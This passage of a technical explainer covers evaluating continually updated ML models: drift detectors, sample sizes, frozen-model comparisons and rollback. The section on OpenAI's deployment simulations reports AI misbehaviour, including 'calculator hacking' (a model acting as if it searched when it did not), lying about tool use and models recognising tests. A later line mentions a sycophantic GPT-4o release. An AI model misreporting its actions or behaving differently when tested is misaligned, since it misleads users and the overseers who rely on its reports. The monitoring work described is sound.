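Researchers who study medical software call this gradual decline "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated rules for approving successive updates and found that bio-creep regularly occurred under rules that did not control the overall error rate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a fixed reference in one related case. It can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a device in advance. If a company later seeks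 clearance for a new device by comparing it with that one, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan, according to RAPS (2024), a professional body for regulatory specialists. The rule doesn't require comparing every update with the original.

Comparing each checkpoint only with the original can hide forgetting. If the model detected 50% of card skimming at release, 90% after an update in March and 60% now, it is still better than the original but has lost most of what it gained in March. The company should also compare each score with the one from just after the model learned the skill. Comparing with the previous checkpoint still helps find which update caused a sudden drop.

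Comparing checkpoints against a fixed reference is harder when the world changes, because some of the stored answers become wrong. When the refund policy changes, the company should correct the affected test cases and run both the reference and the new checkpoint on the corrected set, so that the new checkpoint doesn't lose points for answers that are now right.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each of 34 independent tests in a week has a 5% chance of reporting a loss that isn't real, the chance of at least one false report is 83%. A stricter threshold for each test reduces this risk but makes small losses harder to detect. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the usual methods for controlling such errors over a series of tests assume the data doesn't drift.

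### How many rare cases a test needs

A model that fails on 1% of cases has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 independent cases in a row (0.99³⁰⁰). Zero failures in 300 trials therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering this limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Detecting a change takes more cases. If p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates, and each checkpoint runs on its own random sample, the number of cases needed per checkpoint is about

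n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, which looks for changes in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. The formula gives about 2,300 cases per checkpoint for a rise from 1% to 2%, and about 23,500 for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. The payments company would need 23 weeks to collect 2,300 cases of the new fraud at 100 a week.

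Larger changes are easier to detect. If the share of frauds the model misses rises from 10% to 15%, about 680 cases are enough.

Running both checkpoints on the same cases can also reduce the number of cases needed, because only those where the checkpoints disagree provide evidence of a change. Suppose failures rise from 1% to 2%. If the new checkpoint fails wherever the old one did, plus on another 1% of cases, about 800 shared cases are enough. If it fixes all the old failures and fails on a different 2%, the test needs about 2,350. The number needed therefore depends on how many cases the new checkpoint fixes and how many it breaks, which the average failure rates don't show.

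These figures assume independent cases. Three hundred rewordings of ten attacks mostly test ten attacks, however small the calculated margin of error.

### A test set that exposes rare-event skew

A model that raises too many alarms scores well on a test made up only of incidents, so an operator also needs three other kinds of case and a separate score for each. The table gives an invented example for the payments company.

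| Part | Contents | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Confirmed frauds, both recent and older | 80% caught | 92% caught |
| Harmless lookalikes | Legitimate payments that resemble recent frauds | 5% flagged | 19% flagged |
| Ordinary traffic | A random sample of legitimate live payments | 0.1% flagged | 0.4% flagged |
| Old skills | Cases the model once handled well that recent traffic lacks | 84% correct | 79% correct |

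If the company pooled 700 incidents with 100 cases of every other kind, the overall score would rise from 84% to 90%. But on a million payments a week, false alarms would rise from about 1,000 to 4,000, and the model would also have lost some of its old skills.

The company should keep whole groups of related incidents out of training and use them for testing. If one version of an attack is in the replay buffer and a near-copy is in the test set, the model can pass by memorising the version it trained on. Scoring recent and older incidents separately shows whether training on last week's fraud has made the model worse at detecting earlier kinds.

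For a fraud detector, **harmless lookalikes** might be genuine gift-card purchases from new accounts. For a chatbot, they might be questions that share words or formatting with recent attacks. They are the most direct test of whether the model has learned what makes an incident harmful or only what incidents look like.

The sample of ordinary traffic, like the company's inspections, has to include payments the model did not flag. If the company adds frauds to the sample at their natural base rate, it can also compare the sum of the risk scores with the actual number of frauds to check whether the scores are inflated.

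**Old skills.** Some of these tests should cover skills that the replay buffer leaves out. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to identify the stance of Chinese texts and tested it on four skills absent from replay. Without replay, accuracy on those skills fell by an average of 4.3 points. Replaying one old task still left a loss of 4.0 points, while replaying four produced a gain of 0.9. A test of only the single replayed task would have missed most of the damage. Each skill should also have its own score. Marek and colleagues averaged three science and general-knowledge benchmarks in their Verilog experiment, but a release test that did so could miss a large loss on one of them.

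The company should set a limit for each part in advance, so that a gain on incidents can't offset a rise in false alarms. If the new checkpoint fails, the four scores won't show whether replay was responsible. To find out, the company can train models that differ only in replay rate, as in the experiment suggested earlier for language models, and compare them on all four parts.

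## Detecting drift in live use

Fixed test sets show whether a new checkpoint has kept its known skills, but not whether live traffic has moved away from the cases they contain, so an operator also has to score the model on live traffic.

### Scoring each event before learning from it

In test-then-train evaluation, the model makes a prediction for each new event, the operator scores it when the true answer arrives, and only then does the event become training data. Every event therefore serves as a test case that the model has not yet learned. If aₜ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the average accuracy after t events is

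Aₜ = [(t − 1) · Aₜ₋₁ + aₜ] / t.

This average reacts slowly. A model that gets 95% of a million payments right and then only 60% of the next 10,000 still averages 94.7%. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) describes two remedies, averaging over a sliding window of recent events and gradually reducing the weight of old predictions. An operator that updates in batches can test the model on a whole batch before training on it, as *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data* (2020) does.

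Even average accuracy on recent events can be high while the model loses old skills, because the next event often resembles the last few. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) used a stream of photographs of 10,788 landmarks, ordered by timestamp. A rule that ignored the photograph and repeated the previous label was right 50% of the time, against 0.01% for random guessing. The researchers then trained networks either on the newest photographs or on a uniform sample of all photographs so far. In the table, retention is the final model's accuracy on test photographs from the whole stream.

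| Training data | Test-then-train accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Newest photographs, training only the last layer | 82% | 5% |
| Newest photographs, training all layers | 78% | 7% |
| Uniform sample, training all layers | 34% | 42% |

Networks that had forgotten almost everything scored more than twice as high on test-then-train accuracy as the network that remembered most. Hammoud and colleagues propose testing on events just far enough ahead that repeating recent labels no longer helps. On the landmark stream, that meant skipping 256 photographs. Accuracy then fell by about 70% for the networks trained on the newest photographs, and the network trained on a uniform sample scored much higher than they did. A network trained on half new and half uniformly sampled photographs did about as well on this measure as the uniform-sample network, but retained less.

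The payments company still needs to measure ordinary test-then-train accuracy. If 50 similar frauds arrive in an hour, blocking the next one is useful even if the model has learned nothing lasting. But the company can learn little from this score about frauds that are absent from current traffic, so it also needs the old-skills tests from the previous section.

### Page–Hinkley

A drift detector decides when a change in a series of scores is large enough to raise an alarm. The Page–Hinkley test looks for a lasting rise in a number x, such as a daily error rate:

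1. Update x̄ₜ, the mean of all the values so far.
2. Add the latest deviation to a running total, mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − x̄ₜ − d). The tolerance d is a small rise that the operator is willing to ignore.
3. Raise an alarm if the total has climbed more than h above its lowest point so far.

Subtracting d makes the total tend to fall while the error rate is steady, but a lasting rise in errors makes it climb. Swapping the signs gives a test for a decrease in a rate, such as the drop in Composer's edit rate that Cursor noticed through monitoring.

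Suppose the payments company checks 100 payments a day and sets d to 0.5. The error rate jumps on day 6.

| Day | Errors | Running mean | Total | Climb from lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.00 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.50 | −1.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.00 | −1.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 5.50 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 9 | 6.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 |
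| 8 | 8 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 5.75 |
| 9 | 9 | 6.56 | 5.69 | 7.69 |

The alarm comes on day 7 if h is 4, on day 8 if h is 5 and on day 9 if h is 7. A higher threshold adds a little delay but makes false alarms much rarer. Suppose the readings have a known mean and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and d is 0.5. A one-point rise then takes an average of about 8 readings to detect if h is 4 and about 10 if h is 5. The average time between false alarms increases from about 340 readings to about 940.

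The running mean can hide a change that comes early. If the company saw exactly 5 errors a day for five days and exactly 6 after that, the climb would peak at 0.73 and then shrink as the mean caught up, so the alarm would never sound. Fixing the mean at its value from a trusted period prevents this. With the mean fixed at 5 and h set to 5, the alarm would sound on the eleventh day of the higher rate.

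### ADWIN

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent results and drops the older ones when they no longer match the newer ones. Each result is a number from 0 to 1, for example 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.

1. Add the newest result to the window.
2. Split the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁, and compare their averages. Repeat this for other split points.
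3. Treat a difference as a real change if it is larger than

   ε = √( ln(4n/q) / (2m) ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

4. If any split passes this test, drop the oldest results and check again, until no split passes.

The setting q is an upper limit on the chance of a false alarm at any one step while the true rate is constant. Suppose the window holds 1,000 results with 5% errors, the error rate then rises to 25%, and q is 0.05. Splitting the window where the change happened gives these values:

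| New results | Difference | ε | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.250 | Keep the whole window |
| 150 | 0.20 | 0.209 | Keep the whole window |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.186 | Drop old results |

If the observed rates match the true ones exactly, the alarm comes after about 170 new results. Lowering q to 0.001 makes false alarms rarer but delays this alarm to about 240 results. Smaller changes take far longer to detect. At q = 0.05, a rise from 5% to 15% takes about 1,580 new results.

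*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama and colleagues, 2013) explains that a short fixed-length window adapts quickly but performs worse in stable periods, while a long one reacts slowly. ADWIN lets the window grow while results are stable and shortens it after a change. The survey also describes an industrial boiler where detectors of this kind gave reasonable results on sensor readings, although one-sided outliers were easy to mistake for real changes. A detector monitoring a deployed model could make the same mistake with a brief burst of incidents.

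### Comparing the live model with a frozen one

A detector shows that a result has changed, but the cause could be the world or the model's own updates. To separate them, the operator keeps a frozen copy of an earlier checkpoint and runs it on the same inputs as the live model. If the two were identical at the start, any later change in the live model's result splits into two parts:

live now − frozen then = (live now − frozen now) + (frozen now − frozen then).

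The first bracket measures the effect of the updates on current inputs. The second measures the effect of changes in the inputs, because the frozen model's weights stay the same. Suppose the payments company's model flagged 0.5% of payments at release. The live model now flags 1.2%, and the frozen copy flags 0.7% of the same payments. The updates then account for 0.5 percentage points of the 0.7-point rise, and changes in the payments account for the other 0.2.

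The company has to look at errors as well as alarms. *Don't Drift Away*, by Cossu, Bacciu and colleagues, distinguishes virtual drift, where the inputs change but the rule linking them to correct answers doesn't, from real drift, where that rule changes. In their example, a lender may start to receive applications from people with different incomes (virtual drift), or an economic change may make the same income a sign of a different risk (real drift). If only the risk changes, the frozen model's outputs stay the same, and the lender finds out only when it compares them with actual defaults.

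Running a second model on all traffic roughly doubles the computation, but a random sample is usually enough. Checking 10,000 of the million weekly payments adds about 1% more computation, and a flag rate of 1% then has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. For an LLM, the frozen setup needs the same system prompt, tools and sampling settings, plus the old memory store if the system keeps one.

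The comparison becomes less reliable when the model's outputs affect later inputs. If an update makes the live model block more foreign payments, fraudsters may switch to domestic ones. The frozen model's results will then change too, and the company will mistake an effect of its own update for external drift. In a chat, the user's second message responds to the live model's first answer, so the frozen model has to continue a conversation it would not have had. Giving the frozen model a small, random group of users solves the chat problem but not the fraud problem, because fraudsters respond to the system as a whole. It also leaves some customers with an outdated model.

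### What to measure in a language model

An LLM's prompts rarely have a single correct answer, so operators have to combine several measures. The useful figure for each is the difference between the live and frozen models' scores on the same prompts.

| Measure | What a change may indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Safety training has spread to harmless requests, or has weakened | Users may be making more harmful requests |
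| Tool use (how often, and how often calls fail) | An agent is avoiding work or has forgotten a format | A tool may have changed or gone offline |
| Answer length | The model has picked up the style of its recent data | Users may be asking simpler questions |
| Divergence between output distributions | The updates have changed behaviour of any kind | The change may be an intended improvement |
| Grades from people or another model | Answers have become better or worse | The grader may share the model's faults, or change |

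To estimate the divergence, the operator samples answers from the live model and averages log(p_live / p_frozen) over their tokens, where p_live and p_frozen are the probabilities the two models give to each sampled token. Averaging can hide an important change at a single token. Suppose the probability that an answer opens with a refusal rises from 1% to 20%, and nothing else changes. The divergence is about 0.43 at the first token, but only 0.0014 per token over a 300-token answer. The operator should therefore record the divergence at the first few tokens separately.

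Another model can grade thousands of answers, but updating that grader can make the live model appear to drift when it hasn't. The operator can fix the grader's version and instructions, and regrade the same set of old answers at every check, because a change in those grades means the grader has changed. People can grade a smaller random sample to find errors that the grader and the live model share.

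### OpenAI's tests on past conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI tests a new model on old ChatGPT traffic. The study used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

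1. Choose user messages at random from the previous model's conversations, and keep each conversation up to that point.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use a grader with fixed instructions to measure the rates of 20 known kinds, such as hateful content or lying about tool use.
5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real traffic and compare the rates with the forecasts.

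OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared simulated deployment with the company's existing tests for forbidden content, which use prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the existing tests in seven. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing tests in 16. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

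The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

On average, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay where it was under the previous model, although they were closer in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight, but a developer learns which categories those are only after release. Rates probably change little between frequent updates, so simulation may be more useful for comparing a new checkpoint with a reference from months earlier than with yesterday's version.

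To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The model and the source of the conversations were the same as in live use, so any gap between these results and its live rates had to come from the test setup. This gap explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. An operator can check its frozen-model comparison by testing whether the live model reproduces its own live rates on replayed conversations.

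Tools are especially hard to reproduce because the files and websites an agent used may have changed. For internal coding agents, the researchers had another LLM imitate the tools' responses. A judging model mistook the simulated sessions for the real ones 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when this LLM could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool calls. Without these aids, the judging model did so 11.6% of the time.

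Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for traditional test sets.

Misbehaviour rates also varied within a single release, and for the typical category they varied more within a release than between releases. Changes to system prompts may explain part of this. An operator that compares this month's rate with last month's could easily mistake this variation for the effect of a weight update, so it needs to run a frozen model alongside the updated one.

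### Late labels, rare incidents and repeated checks

Test-then-train evaluation needs true answers, which may arrive late. *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018) points out that the operator then has to match a stream of events with a stream of labels. Composer's users respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks. If a fraud report takes three weeks and a new checkpoint goes live every five hours, the report is about a decision made by a model roughly 100 versions old.

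The payments company should therefore store the checkpoint's name and its original prediction with every payment. The survey of delayed labels also recommends scoring a second prediction, made just before the label arrives. The original prediction's score shows how well customers were served, and comparing it with the second score shows whether the current model would do better.

A stronger model's answers can substitute for missing labels. *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis* (2026) tests this on several security tasks by checking whether gains measured against a stronger model's answers track gains measured against the true labels. This is risky if the live model also trains on those answers, because the two models will then agree more often, even where both are wrong.

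A change in the rate of rare incidents is hard to detect from a single check. With 100 frauds a week and a check every five hours, each check covers about three. An alarm set at eight or more will go off by chance in about 1.2% of checks, but if fraud doubles, a single check has only a 26% chance of raising it. The company should add up rare events over several checks, because a weekly total of about 200 frauds instead of 100 would be unmistakable.

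Even a very large sample can miss rare misbehaviour. OpenAI's researchers wanted to be 95% sure of noticing every new kind of misbehaviour above a certain rate, allowing for up to ten new kinds. They assumed that their audit would catch any kind that occurred at least ten times. With about 700,000 answers, they could meet this target only for kinds that occurred in more than 0.0029% of answers, or about 20 expected cases. Finding rarer kinds requires tests that deliberately provoke them.

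At a 5% false-alarm rate, the 34 weekly checks from the previous section would give about 1.7 false alarms a week (34 × 0.05). If the company tracks 20 measures, it will get 34 false alarms a week, and staff will soon stop investigating them. Setting the rate for each check at 0.05/34, or about 0.15%, reduces false alarms on one measure to about one every 20 weeks. At this stricter rate, detecting a rise in missed frauds from 10% to 15% would take about 1,400 cases per checkpoint instead of 680.

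Alternatively, the company can repeat a failed check on fresh data before acting. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, two in a row would happen about once every 12 weeks. This works well for gradual changes, but if a fault could do serious harm within hours, the company should pause releases while it repeats the check.

### Responding to an alarm

The right response depends on the cause, which the frozen model can help identify. The table assumes the company has labels for both models' recent predictions.

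| Live model | Frozen model | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Steady | The updates | Pause, roll back and inspect the buffer |
| Worse | Equally worse | The world | Replace outdated examples and train on new ones |
| Steady | Worse | The world, but the updates have kept up | Continue |

Pausing training and releases prevents further damage but leaves the faulty checkpoint in service. Reweighting, or replaying the suspect events less often or with smaller importance weights, suits records that are correct but have too much influence. In the outlier bandit, full importance weights brought the agent's choices back to about the level of uniform replay. But reweighting takes effect only through further training, and a wrong label still pushes the model in the wrong direction, even with a small weight.

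Rolling back restores earlier behaviour immediately, as when OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. It also discards everything useful the model has learned since. When the cause is world drift, rolling back can make performance worse, because the older checkpoint is even more out of date.

Restoring old weights without cleaning the buffer can recreate the fault, because the next updates train on the same bad records. Waiting for new records to replace them may take too long. If each update replaces a random 2% of the buffer, about half of the bad records will remain after 34 updates, which is about a week if updates run every five hours. The company also has to check the data that the faulty model generated while it was live, such as labels from inspections it triggered unnecessarily.

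The best evidence for cleaning the buffer comes from Ashrafee and colleagues, whose method replaces stored examples of a class after its appearance changes. After one round of drift on CIFAR-10 images, it raised the accuracy of plain replay with a 5,000-slot buffer from 47.6% to 73.9%. The experiment tested world drift without a rollback, so it supports the general idea of removing harmful examples but doesn't show how well cleaning the buffer works together with a rollback. Ashrafee and colleagues also warn that an attacker could introduce changes smoothly enough to delay detection and keep corrupted examples in the buffer.

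A company that suspects certain records of causing a fault can test this by restoring the last good checkpoint and training two copies, one with the suspect records and one without, using the same settings and number of updates. If the fault returns only in the first copy, the company should delete those records before it resumes training. If it returns in both, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the reward or the sampling rule, and deleting the records will not be enough.
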